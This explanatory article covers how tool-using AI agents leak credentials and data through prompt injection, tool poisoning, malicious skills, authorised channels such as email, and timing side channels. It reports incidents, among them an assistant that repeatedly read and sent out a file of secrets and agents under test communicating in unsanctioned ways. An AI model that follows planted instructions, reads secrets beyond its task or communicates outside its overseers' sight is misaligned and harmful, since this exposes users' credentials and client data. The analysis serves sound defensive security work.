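# Credential theft, exfiltration through authorised channels, and side-channel leakage in tool-using AI agents

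## Tool-using agents, their credentials and their connections

A large language model takes in text and produces text. On its own, it can describe how to look up a court date but cannot do the lookup. An AI agent combines the same kind of model with a program that runs tools for it. The model writes a request, such as a database query or an email, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, use a definition from the software developer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

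To be useful, a tool-using agent needs credentials for the services it works with. It also reads private material and can communicate with the outside world. It can therefore leak information in ways that a plain chatbot mostly cannot. Someone may obtain its credentials, private data may go out through its own email or web access, and an observer may use its delays and error messages to infer information that it never sent.

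Suppose a law firm runs an assistant of this kind, with much the same access a trainee would get in their first week. It reads the firm's inbox, queries a client database, reads and writes files on a shared drive, sends mail and fetches web pages.

### The agent loop

The program around the model, called the harness, builds the text that the model receives, runs the tool calls and supplies the keys. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex works internally, and the law firm's assistant would work similarly.

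Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to tell a client, Ms Adeyemi, when her hearing is. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at that step. In Codex this includes general instructions, a list of the available tools with their arguments, a message about permissions, the user's standing instructions, a note on the current working folder and, last, the request. The model then outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. Here it outputs a tool call to search the client database for the name Adeyemi. The model has no direct access to the database. The harness runs the query with a key that it holds, appends the record to the context and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a tool call to send an email. The harness sends it, appends the confirmation and calls the model a third time,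 and the model returns a final answer to the lawyer, which ends the loop. This simple errand takes three calls to the model, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

Tool output is everything a tool returns, including error messages, debug text and any data that comes with the answer. The lawyer wanted a date, but the client's record may also hold her home address, her bank details and the lowest settlement she would accept, and all of it is now in the context.

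A secret that enters the conversation history usually stays there, because Codex sends the whole history again with every request so that the server running the model need not store anything between requests. If each of *n* steps adds about the same amount of text, *k*, the harness sends roughly *k·n(n+1)/2* in total, and Bolin acknowledges that this growth is quadratic. A password that appears in the tool output of step 3 of a 40-step task is therefore sent to the model's provider in each of the 37 remaining steps, and any later tool call could send it somewhere else. When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction, but a summary may still contain the password.

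Harnesses also keep a transcript. According to Pirch and colleagues, it typically holds the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the model's intermediate reasoning, and the settings determine how much of this the user sees. The lawyer may see one line confirming that the email was sent, while the transcript holds Ms Adeyemi's full record. Operators want transcripts for debugging and for establishing who did what. But Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety and security, that detailed transcripts can also store credentials and personal details that nobody meant to keep.

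### Instructions and data in one stream

The context mixes text from different people. The firm wrote the general instructions, the lawyer wrote the request, and anyone may have written the emails. Codex marks each item with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) to indicate how much weight it should have, but this does not prevent the model from following instructions in a low-priority item. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), states that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". An NCSC official cited in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* explained that a model predicts the most likely next token (a word or a fragment of one) from all the text so far, and makes no inherent distinction between an instruction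 and a quotation.

Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker places text in material that the agent will read, and the model treats the text as an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the attack direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input, and indirect when the text arrives through outside material such as a web page or a document. The law firm mostly has to worry about the indirect form, because anyone who knows its email address can put text into the inbox. When the lawyer asks for a summary of the morning's mail, one message may contain a sentence asking the assistant for the client list. That sentence sits in the same context as the lawyer's request, and the model may follow it even though a human reader would find it odd.

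The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Models have no such separation, and the NCSC official thought it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection in the same way.

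Training models to ignore instructions that arrive in data can reduce the risk that they follow an attacker's instructions, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that agents need to take direction from what they read. A tool's documentation, for instance, has to change the model's behaviour for the model to use the tool. In their example, a user asks for a summary of one issue on a software project's page, and the agent finds that the issue depends on another and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed the task, and the user is glad of it. An attack differs in where the text came from and how far it shifts the task, and current agents have poor information about the source. The paper also recommends fixed rules outside the model, because if a check correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time,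 an attacker can still search for the 1% of attempts that get through.

Mixing trusted and untrusted text is also standard practice. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used open-source agents, including OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that runs on its user's own machine, and found that all four put both kinds of text into one shared context. They chose one of the four to represent agents with security as a main design goal.

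### Keys, tokens and scope

A credential is a secret that proves the right to act, such as a password or an API key. An API key is a long string that a service issues to a customer, whose programs send it with their requests. An agent of the OpenClaw type needs several credentials to work, including an API key for the model itself and credentials for the user's accounts at other services.

Giving an agent the user's password is the crudest arrangement. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (IETF, 2021), a draft from the body that sets internet standards, lists the problems with sharing passwords with outside applications. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and everything it protects, and the owner can shut out one application only by changing the password for all of them. OAuth, the standard that the draft updates, replaces the password with an access token. The application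 asks the owner for approval, an authorization server issues it a token, and the application presents the token to the service that holds the data. The token has a lifetime and a scope, the set of actions it permits. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) includes a sample token that expires after 3,600 seconds and specifies an "insufficient scope" error for requests that go beyond what a token allows.

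Jones and Hardt's standard concerns bearer tokens. Anyone who has a bearer token can use it "in any way that any other party in possession of it can", with no further proof of identity. They therefore advise against putting a token in a web address, because servers are very likely to log the address and the token with it.

The law firm's harness holds a bearer token for the client database. If that token allows reading and editing every record until midnight, a thief who copies it can do the same from another machine, without using the assistant. A read-only token that expired after an hour would be no harder to steal, but the thief could do less damage with it.

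A token's scope controls what its holder may do at one service, but not what happens to the data afterwards. This limit matters more for agents than for ordinary software. The assistant has permission to read Ms Adeyemi's file and to send mail, but no token records that it must not put the file in an email.

Choosing the right scope is also harder for an agent than for a phone app, whose developer knows in advance what it does and can list its permissions. An agent gets its task in a sentence, and the access it needs can change quickly. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, an agent needs write access to a single comment box to post a comment on an issue, but only read access to summarise the same issue a moment later. An operator who does not want to approve permissions at every turn will tend to grant in advance everything the agent might need.

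### MCP servers and skills

Much of the work of connecting models to these services now uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server is a program that sits between the agent and a service such as the client database. Servers expose tools, resources (material for the model to read) and prompts (Model Context Protocol, 2026, *Overview*). The project's own announcement of its July 2026 revision put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

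Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the protocol's rules on credentials and makes authorization optional. If a server that communicates over the web supports it, the agent's side must send a bearer token with every request, in the header and never in the web address. The server must check that the token was meant for it and must not pass on any other. Servers that run locally should take their credentials from the environment, which is the group of settings that an operating system gives a program when it starts. A program normally passes those settings to the programs it starts, so a key placed there can reach more programs than its owner expects.

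The rules also call for least privilege, which means requesting only the scopes the task needs. If the assistant can read files and then has to write one, the server identifies the missing scope and the agent's side requests a new token covering both the old scopes and the new one. Keeping the earlier permissions is convenient, but the scope can grow over a long session, and nothing in the procedure shrinks it.

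MCP also brings other people's text into the model's context, because the model reads each tool's description as guidance. Kim and colleagues list tool poisoning, the planting of malicious instructions in a tool's name or description, as a distinct attack. The harness does not necessarily contain what an outside tool does. Bolin states that the Codex sandbox, which restricts files and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, so tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Record-keeping now reaches further, because the tracing described in Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) lets an operator see a tool call, and whatever the server calls downstream, as one connected record.

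A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. Pirch and colleagues report marketplaces with over a million skills. They also explain that a skill generally describes how to reach a goal, not a fixed sequence of actions. The model picks the tool calls at run time, so the same skill can lead to different actions with a different model or context. Reading a skill before installing it is therefore weaker protection than reading a program, but it is still worth doing because VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. If the law firm installs a skill for formatting court filings, the skill's instructions enter the same context as the clients' records, and any code in it may run on the machine where the harness keeps its keys.

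### What an agent has that a plain chatbot lacks

A language model by itself is stateless, meaning it returns text and keeps nothing between requests. Granados writes that without tools, the user has to carry out the model's advice, such as by opening the calendar or sending the email. This is slow, but a bad output has no consequences unless a person acts on it.

Kim and colleagues compare simple chatbots with agents in a table of seven design choices. At one end is a chatbot with no outside data, sensitive data, tools or memory. At the other is an agent that reads arbitrary outside material, has access to arbitrary sensitive data, calls arbitrary tools and remembers across sessions. They treat each choice as a sliding scale and find that moving towards the agent end makes the system more useful but gives attackers more ways in. The model itself is stateless, but the harness stores notes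 and puts them back into the next context, so a leak lasts longer. Qi and colleagues describe how a secret that an agent picks up early can persist in its memory, reappear in its traces and enter later plans. Permissions add to the harm because they let an agent cause side effects that can't be reliably undone, such as sending an email.

All three kinds of leak are easy to picture at the law firm:

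- A database query fails, and the error text that comes back contains the bearer token, which now sits in the context and in the log for anyone with access to the log to copy and use.
- An outsider's email carries an injected instruction, and the assistant, using its ordinary permission to send mail, replies with a confidential settlement draft attached.
- A visitor who may ask the assistant general questions, but may not see client files, notices that it answers more slowly about people who are in the database, and so learns who the firm's clients are.

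Qi and colleagues describe three threats as "execution-time threat classes uncommon in stateless LLMs": credential theft through tool access, exfiltration through authorised channels, and side-channel leakage through timing, error codes or response sizes. "Uncommon" is accurate, since a user can also paste a password into an ordinary chatbot. The survey introduces all three in one sentence, with a few examples in brackets. It returns to exposed secrets in a separate paragraph and lists the other two again in a table of threats, but none of these passages measures how often the leaks happen or how much gets out.

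## Three kinds of leak, defined and told apart

Qi and colleagues define each of their three kinds of leak by a different criterion. An event counts as credential theft because of what someone loses, as exfiltration through an authorised channel because of the route the data takes, and as side-channel leakage because of the kind of signal that carries the data. Every leak has a loss, a route and a signal, so one event can fit two of the definitions, and some events fit none.

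Credential theft happens when someone comes to hold, in a usable form, a credential they have no right to. The owner loses authority as well as information. An outsider who reads Ms Adeyemi's file knows what it contained that day, but one who copies the database token can come back the next day for new files. The firm can make the copied token useless by revoking it, but it can't undo the disclosure of information such as the lowest settlement Ms Adeyemi would accept.

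Exfiltration through an authorised channel happens when an action the agent had permission to take, such as sending an email, sharing a file or fetching a web page, passes data to someone who should not have it. Every access check succeeds, and the fault lies in sending that content to that recipient.

Side-channel leakage happens when nobody transmits a secret but an observer works it out from a by-product of the agent's normal operation, such as the time a reply takes.

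The list also leaves gaps. If an agent broke out of its sandbox through a software flaw and uploaded client files over a connection that nobody had allowed, it would have leaked no credential, used an unauthorised route and copied the data directly, so none of the three definitions would fit. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, a review of 66 studies, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) argue that sorting attacks along a single dimension can hide the path an attack takes through a system. They label each threat by the part of the agent it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of agent on which researchers have tested it, and they allow several labels in each category. The security property labels help tell leaks apart. Stealing a token violates confidentiality, and using it also violates what they call action and authorization integrity,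 the requirement that actions stay within delegated authority. Inferring a client's name from a delay violates only confidentiality.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea that a program can leak data through routes nobody thought to guard dates back at least to Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). The paper considers a customer who gives data to a service, a program that someone else wrote and that the customer may not trust. Access controls can stop the service from reading anything it was not given, but they cannot stop it from passing the customer's input to the service's author. Lampson observed that a service that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, while a leak generally leaves no sign. He called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

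Lampson then listed ways a service could leak data to its owner. A service with a memory can keep the data until its owner next calls it. It can write the data to a file in the owner's directory, create a temporary file that the owner may read, or send the owner a message through the operating system's messaging facility. It can hide information in the bill, since the owner must get a copy. It can signal through file locks by opening and closing files that the owner's program is also trying to use. It can also vary its load on the machine, so that a program running at the same time can read the message from changes in speed. This method is noisy and may be very slow, but he noted that a suitable code will get information through as long as the effect on speed is not zero.

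He sorted the routes into three classes. Storage channels are places maintained by the operating system that the service can write to and an outside program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. Covert channels are "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on system load. He classed all his other examples as storage channels.

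An agent's mail tool fits best among the legitimate channels, which Shmatikov calls "declared outputs" in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. The law firm gave the assistant a mail tool to send information to people. The tool could also count as a storage channel, since Lampson put messages sent through the operating system in that category. Either way, it isn't covert, because mail exists to carry information. Qi and colleagues nevertheless describe an agent's permissions for email, cloud drives and web requests as a "covert export path". They seem to use "covert" in its everyday sense, since the sending is open and only its purpose is hidden. Their wording could lead a defender to look for odd timing patterns when the settlement draft left as an attachment to an ordinary email.

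The technical vocabulary has also changed since 1973. Millen, in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, reports that specialists came to call storage and timing channels covert, and to treat legitimate channels as examples of "information hiding". In his account, a covert channel connects two processes that may not communicate but do so by affecting something they share. In information hiding, the two parties may talk, but only about certain subjects, and one of them hides forbidden content in the permitted conversation. The assistant's position resembles information hiding, because it may write to outside addresses but may not tell them everything it knows. So the mail tool is not a covert channel under the later usage either.

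Lampson's remedies show why agents are awkward to confine. Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, is sufficient but impractical. A looser rule lets it call other programs if they are trusted or also confined. For legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer calling the program decides everything that goes into the channel. The customer can work out the bill in advance from published prices and refuse any other amount. For system load, the operating system has to make the program follow a pattern set by the customer, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads. Where that is too inefficient, a customer willing to accept some leakage can limit how much information the channel can carry.

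In a 1975 reply to Lampson, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would carry an unreasonable performance penalty. The first half of that conclusion does not apply well to agents. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of a bill would limit what it could carry to a few bits or tens of bits, but an email is free text composed by the model. To mask it, the lawyer would have to settle the wording beforehand, which would remove most of her reason for using the assistant.

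### Cooperating and unwitting senders

Lampson's service leaks because its author wrote it to leak. The law firm's assistant leaks unintentionally, when a visitor notices that it answers more slowly about people who are in the database. Researchers on processor security call the first a covert channel and the second a side channel. According to *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), the sender and receiver in a covert channel are both malicious and communicate intentionally, while the sender in a side channel is the victim and communicates unintentionally. *Time Protection* (2018) makes the same distinction, describing a side channel's sender as an unwitting party who leaks through normal operation.

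Usage varies. *Your Processor Leaks Information* (2016) treats a side channel as a special case of a covert channel, one that works without a colluding program. It also explains that two colluding programs can make better use of a mechanism than a spy watching a victim, so the capacity of the covert channel is an upper bound on that of the corresponding side channel, and closing the covert channel closes the side channel too. This holds whichever terms one prefers. A defender can therefore measure a leak with a cooperating sender and treat the result as an upper limit on what an unwitting sender could leak through the same mechanism.

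A distinction based on intention is hard to apply to prompt injection. An agent that follows a planted instruction is not malicious, and its owner is the victim, yet it may send exactly what the attacker asked for. *Seeds of SEED* (2021), a paper on processor cache design, gives a more workable test. It calls a channel legitimate if the system's designer meant it to carry information and incidental otherwise, then classifies incidental channels by who controls their input. An adversary who measures a computer's power use to learn when the victim is running a demanding program is using the power supply as a side channel. If the adversary can also make the processor work or sleep at will, the power supply becomes a covert channel.

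The same test works for the assistant. A delay that arises because the database takes longer to fetch an existing record is a side channel. If an outsider's email has induced the assistant to vary its delays according to what it finds in the files, the delay is a covert channel, because the outsider controls what goes into the signal. Someone timing the responses may be unable to tell the two apart, but they need different defences, since resistance to prompt injection helps only against the covert channel.

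### Non-interference

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, set a standard that does not require such a list. They treated a system as a machine whose users issue commands. Commands change the machine's state, and the state determines what output each user gets. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

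In symbols, let *w* be any sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it. Let ⟦*w*⟧ᵤ be the output that user *u* gets after the machine has run the whole sequence from its initial state. Let *P*(*w*) be the same sequence with every command issued by a member of group *G* struck out. Then *G* does not interfere with group *G′*, written *G* :| *G′*, if and only if

⟦*w*⟧ᵤ = ⟦*P*(*w*)⟧ᵤ for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *G′*.

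At the law firm, let *G* be the clerks who enter client records and *G′* the visitors who may ask the assistant general questions. Suppose a clerk adds Ms Adeyemi to the database and a visitor then asks whether the firm handles tenancy disputes. Deleting the clerk's command from this history leaves only the visitor's question. If the visitor gets the same output either way, and the same holds for every other history, the clerks do not interfere with the visitors. Goguen and Meseguer give a similar example. If the commands that create or change a file do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done.

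The equation covers only what the formal model counts as output. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the output function contains everything the system tells a user, and did not try to describe what users learn by other means. A delay therefore breaks the equation only if the formal model includes the time of the reply in the output. Goguen and Meseguer also left out user authentication and the inference of forbidden facts from permitted ones. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Noninterference and Nondeducibility*, add an implicit assumption that the initial state holds no sensitive information and secrets enter only through commands. An agent whose harness holds a database key when it starts does not satisfy that assumption.

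A version for agents therefore has to vary the secret itself. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, which describes a defence that checks each tool call just before it runs, provide one. Let *c* be a context, including any text an attacker has planted in it, and let *s* be a secret. A model can produce different text from the same context, so what leaves the agent is a matter of probability. Write *E*(*c*, *s*) for the probability distribution over everything that leaves, in order, with the final answer included. The requirement is that

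*d*(*E*(*c*, *s*₀), *E*(*c*, *s*₁)) ≤ *δ* for every context *c* and every two values *s*₀ and *s*₁ of the secret,

where *d* is a distance between distributions and *δ* is the tolerance. If *d* is total variation distance, a *δ* of 0.01 means that an observer who starts with even odds between two values of the secret, and watches one run, will guess right at most 50.5% of the time. The comparison uses the raw bytes of what leaves, so an attacker gains nothing by having the agent encode or paraphrase the secret. It lists events in order, however, and a difference in delay alone would not register unless the list also recorded times.

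Li and colleagues call this "the yardstick we measure against, not a property we claim". A finite sample of runs cannot settle whether an agent meets it, because the requirement concerns whole distributions across every context an attacker might supply. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes another defence for tool-calling agents, which blocks direct flows of data to unauthorised destinations. It likewise does not claim full non-interference where information leaks through timing or through the agent's choice of what to do next. According to the paper, fully tracking such flows is impractical because the model's internal reasoning is opaque.

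All three kinds of leak violate non-interference. If the database token changes, so does the error text that a log reader gets. If Ms Adeyemi's lowest settlement changes, so does the email to the outsider. Removing her record shortens the visitor's wait, which counts as a violation if the output includes the time of the reply. For credential theft, though, non-interference covers only the disclosure. The thief's later use of the token is a matter of who may issue commands in whose name, and Goguen and Meseguer left authentication out.

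The standard is also too strict for useful work. When the lawyer asks the assistant to email Ms Adeyemi the date of her hearing, the email depends on a confidential record, so sending it violates strict non-interference even though everyone wants it sent. *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts the property to agents by specifying which leakage is allowed, and the 1982 paper already had a policy under which two groups may communicate only through a named channel. For an agent, the exception has to specify content and recipient as well as the channel. If the firm exempts all mail, a confidential draft sent by mail complies with the policy. Qi and colleagues similarly adopt contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges each flow by who shares what about whom, with whom and on what terms. Under this theory, the hearing date may go to Ms Adeyemi but the settlement draft may not go to her opponent,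 although both would travel by the same mail tool.

### Who may be on the receiving end

How a leak happens depends partly on whether the potential recipient can influence the agent or only watch it.

- The author of planted text controls an email, document or web page that the agent reads. This person may have no access at all to the firm's systems, and so needs the agent to act as a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority induces to use it on their behalf.
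- A malicious tool author supplies a tool or skill that the user installs. *ContextLeak* (2026) sets out three conditions for stealing the context this way: the agent must choose the tool, the agent must pass its context to the tool as input, and the tool's code must send that input to the attacker. The code alone cannot see the context, so the attack relies on the tool's name and description. Li and colleagues give the example of a mail skill that comes in two versions with identical code. The instructions in one version call for a fixed template, while those in the other tell the model to copy a credential into the message. Checking the code would not separate them.
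- Another user of a shared agent asks it permitted questions and studies the answers, or benefits when something from one person's session turns up in another's.
- A network observer, such as an internet provider, carries the agent's encrypted traffic and can see its timing and the size of its packets, but not the contents.
- A co-tenant runs programs on the same hardware. *Time Protection* gives the example of a virtual machine in a public cloud that attacks another on the same computer. According to *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), shared model services have a similar problem. They store the beginnings of recent prompts to save work, and a customer who times the responses can learn how other customers' prompts begin.
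- A website sees only the requests that reach it, but it can also choose what to show the agent.
- Sometimes nobody is trying to receive anything. The assistant may attach the wrong file, or a token may sit in a log that no outsider has read. In July 2026, agents under test used a permitted service to communicate in ways that nobody had sanctioned, with no outside attacker.

An attacker who plants text or writes a malicious tool will usually aim for exfiltration, because a cooperative agent can send far more than an observer could infer. A network observer or co-tenant who cannot influence the agent can use only side channels. Leaks can also happen by mistake, and receiving one takes no skill.

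### Hard cases

Suppose a failed query returns error text containing a database token, and the agent reads it into its context but finishes the task without sending it in any email or web request. If the model runs on the firm's own computer and only people entitled to the token can read the transcript, nobody has gained authority they lacked, so the token has been exposed but not stolen. What the agent sends out also doesn't depend on the token's value, so this run gives no sign of interference. The firm still has reason to replace the token, because it may persist in the agent's memory, and one planted instruction would then be enough to make the agent send it out.

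When an agent emails a database access token to an outsider, the leak is both credential theft, because of what the firm loses, and exfiltration through an authorised channel, because of the route. Each label points to a different repair, and the firm needs both. Revoking the token ends the outsider's access to the database, and restricting the agent's email stops further losses by that route.

When an agent uses a hosted model, a token in its context reaches the provider and may be kept in the provider's logs. The firm's contract may well allow the provider to process client records, but the provider never needed the token for the client database. By the definition above, this counts as credential theft because a party with no right to the credential now holds it in a usable form, though "theft" is an odd word when no one set out to take it. Non-interference can't be applied until the firm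 decides whether the provider is among the users who must not see any difference. It is better to settle that policy question before the first incident.

Inferring a client's existence from a delay is clearly a side channel, provided no one has tampered with the assistant. The formal standard does not cover a related case. Suppose the visitor knows from a public court list that Ms Adeyemi has a hearing on Tuesday, and the assistant properly tells callers that the firm's only housing lawyer is in court on Tuesday morning. The visitor could infer from these two facts that Ms Adeyemi may be a client. The visitor was allowed to have both facts, and Goguen and Meseguer expressly excluded this kind of inference.

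**An agent whose choice of link reveals its task.** A website can offer an agent links on different subjects and learn what the agent is working on from the one it follows. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "behavioral covert channel". Under the stricter usage it is a side channel, because the agent is choosing a source for its own task and does not know that the choice reveals anything. The website actively probes the agent by choosing which links to offer, but this is still a side channel under the test in *Seeds of SEED*, because the user's private task determines which link the agent follows. If the page instead told the agent to encode its task in the order of its requests, and the agent obeyed, the channel would be covert.

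### How much of this is new

Ordinary software has always leaked in these ways. Passwords turned up in log files long before anyone built an agent. *Silent Egress* (2026) presents a new attack on agents, but acknowledges that researchers have studied exfiltration and side channels extensively in traditional systems, including attacks that misuse legitimate privileges. As a young researcher, Millen proved that an operating system kernel satisfied a standard security model, and he recalls his shock at then learning that one process in it could signal to another by using up the disk quota. A model can also leak without tools. A plain chatbot can send data out through a chat window that loads images from outside addresses. *Beyond Data Privacy* describes attacks that time a chatbot's responses, and others that infer the length of its words or word fragments from the size of encrypted packets.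 Qi and colleagues accept that the risks they survey are not exclusive to agents, and claim only that the severity and the attack surface are substantially greater with agents.

These kinds of leak are old, so the case for treating agents separately has to rest on how the parts of an attack fit together. Lampson's customer had to worry about a program whose author wanted the data. According to Millen, an attacker exploiting a covert channel needed to plant a hostile program that could find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a cooperating program elsewhere, all without setting off alarms. An agent is already installed and can already search files and send data out, so the attacker may need to supply only a few sentences in an email. Baek and colleagues make a related point about single-agent systems, which concentrate authority and state in one place, and where a compromise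 of the agent's goal, memory or permissions can affect everything it does afterwards.

This combination is dangerous because models have no software-enforced boundary between instructions and data. A web browser also holds its user's login credentials, runs code written by strangers and can contact any server, but its software keeps one site's code from reading another site's data by default.

The reply is strongest for exfiltration, which depends mostly on an outsider's influence over the agent's decisions. It has also changed how researchers look for leaks. *Silent Egress* says that earlier privacy research on language models mostly treated the model as a passive generator of text and inspected its outputs, which misses data that leaves inside a tool call while the visible answer looks harmless. For credential theft the reply is only partly convincing. A key in a log is as dangerous as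 before, but an agent adds more places where the key can end up, and an outsider can persuade the agent to repeat it. The reply is weakest for side channels, since a co-tenant timing a shared cache does not need to influence anyone's agent. Even there, agents add something to observe, because an agent chooses which addresses to visit based on what it has read, whereas a program with fixed behaviour visits the same addresses whatever its user is worried about.

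## How agents expose keys and tokens

The law firm's harness holds the token for the client database, so the model only needs to see the answers to its queries. Many agents don't isolate their keys this way, and copies end up in chats, files, logs and other companies' systems, each with its own set of readers.

### Where a key travels

A key reaches the model most directly when someone types it into the conversation, sometimes because the agent asked for it. *Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests that the identity-management company Okta ran on OpenClaw agents. When the testers told one agent to set up a scheduled task on the social network X, it asked for the user's login details in the chat. The chat ran through a bot on the messaging service Telegram without end-to-end encryption, so the password would have reached Telegram and anyone else with access to the chat, as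 well as the model.

Developers also leave keys in the instruction files that coding agents read to learn a project's rules. According to Radware's *The New .env*, hundreds of public GitHub projects had a live password or access key in one of these files. Some gave access to Google Gemini, OpenAI, or cloud databases that held real data. An agent reads such a file even when its task doesn't need the key, and anyone can read it if the project is public.

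More careful users keep their keys in a configuration file or in environment variables. That protects the keys from people reading the chat, but not from an agent that can open files and run commands. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns users of its coding agents that shell commands can reach all files on the machine, including those outside the project. The agents can also read every environment variable in the session except three, which hold GitLab's own tokens. Kirk and Daly found that OpenClaw can keep secrets in an unencrypted configuration file that the agent can open. After investigating OpenClaw, MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, warned that an attacker could read the configuration files to collect credentials for any connected service.

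An agent that needs one key from a file may read all of them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case found by the network-security company NordLayer, in which a quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in a configuration file that also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. Without any attacker involved, the assistant read the whole file in ten separate sessions over three weeks and sent the contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then wrote for the first time that it had leaked secrets into the session's tool output, and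 recommended rotating them (issuing new ones and cancelling the old). Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer explained that agents do not retain rules between sessions and can repeat the same behaviour in later tasks, so a mistake like this goes on unnoticed.

A key can also enter the context without the agent looking for it. Programmers often print a program's variables while debugging, and the text goes to standard output, which normally appears on the developer's screen. An agent's harness captures standard output and adds it to the context as part of the tool's result. A forgotten debugging line that prints a key is harmless on the developer's own machine, but in an agent's tool it exposes the key to the model whenever it runs.

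Once a key is in the context, it goes to the model's provider and into the transcript. OpenClaw also keeps a long-term memory file and daily notes, so a key the agent writes there can reappear in a later session. If the operator collects logs from several machines in one place, the key goes there too.

Users also deliberately give keys to skills, MCP servers and services that connect agents to other applications. Hyperagent, an agent platform, relied on a connector called Composio. After a security incident at Composio, Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* informed users that neither company could invalidate the API keys that users had given directly to Composio. Users had to revoke each key at the service that issued it and generate a new one. Storing many users' keys in one place makes a service convenient, but also makes it an attractive target. On 16 October 2026, attackers hit OpenCode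 Console, which manages developers' credentials for AI providers, and users reported unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) notes that the company had not disclosed how the attackers got in.

### Why a key in the context needs replacing

Once a key has been in an agent's context, copies may exist in the transcript, the provider's logs, a memory file and anything the agent later sent to its tools. The owner cannot inspect most of these places, or rely on the model never to repeat a key that the harness keeps sending back to it, so it is safest to assume that someone else has the key. Rotating it makes every copy useless without anyone having to find them. GitLab's *Responding to security incidents* advises administrators to identify the token's type, scope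 and owner, then revoke or replace it. Many owners are slow to act. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* cites a 2025 Verizon report that put the median time to remediate a secret leaked in a public code repository at 94 days.

How urgent an incident is depends on whether an outsider has taken the key or only used it through the agent. Suppose a planted email induces a law firm's assistant to alter records in the client database. The outsider has used the firm's token without seeing it, and so holds nothing that works without the assistant. Every action has to pass through the harness, which can refuse or record it. The outsider's influence ends when the firm closes the session and deletes the email, unless the assistant saved the instruction in its memory, where a later session could follow it. The changes to the records remain.

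If the email induces the assistant to send out the token itself, closing the session doesn't stop the thief, who can use a bearer token without going through the harness's checks. The thief has access until the token expires or the firm revokes it. The token GitLab issues to each automated job expires when the job finishes, according to GitLab's *Common breach scenarios*, whereas a static API key works until someone cancels it. Losing an OAuth refresh token is particularly bad, because an application uses it to obtain new access tokens after the old ones expire. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that the US standards agency NIST recommends issuing agents' credentials dynamically, for a named recipient and only for as long as the work requires.

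Misuse inside the session can still do more harm in the short run, because an outsider who steers the assistant can use every credential it holds, while someone who steals one token gets only the access that token permits.

### The theft from METR

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a detailed account of a theft that began with a request to an agent. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal rented server and controlling them through a web dashboard. The dashboard was meant to be reachable from the internet but to admit only people who had signed in through Google. The researcher had "vibe-coded" it, meaning that an AI tool had written it from general instructions. It had a fail-open flaw, so when the login check stopped working, it let visitors in without warning the researcher. The dashboard stayed open for several days.

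The server held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer that gave access only to public models. METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI tools. After finding the dashboard, the attacker asked an agent for its provider key and got it. The attacker also installed an SSH key, a credential for logging in to the server remotely, and over three weeks used model credits worth about $600,000 at commercial prices. The developer had given METR the credits for free.

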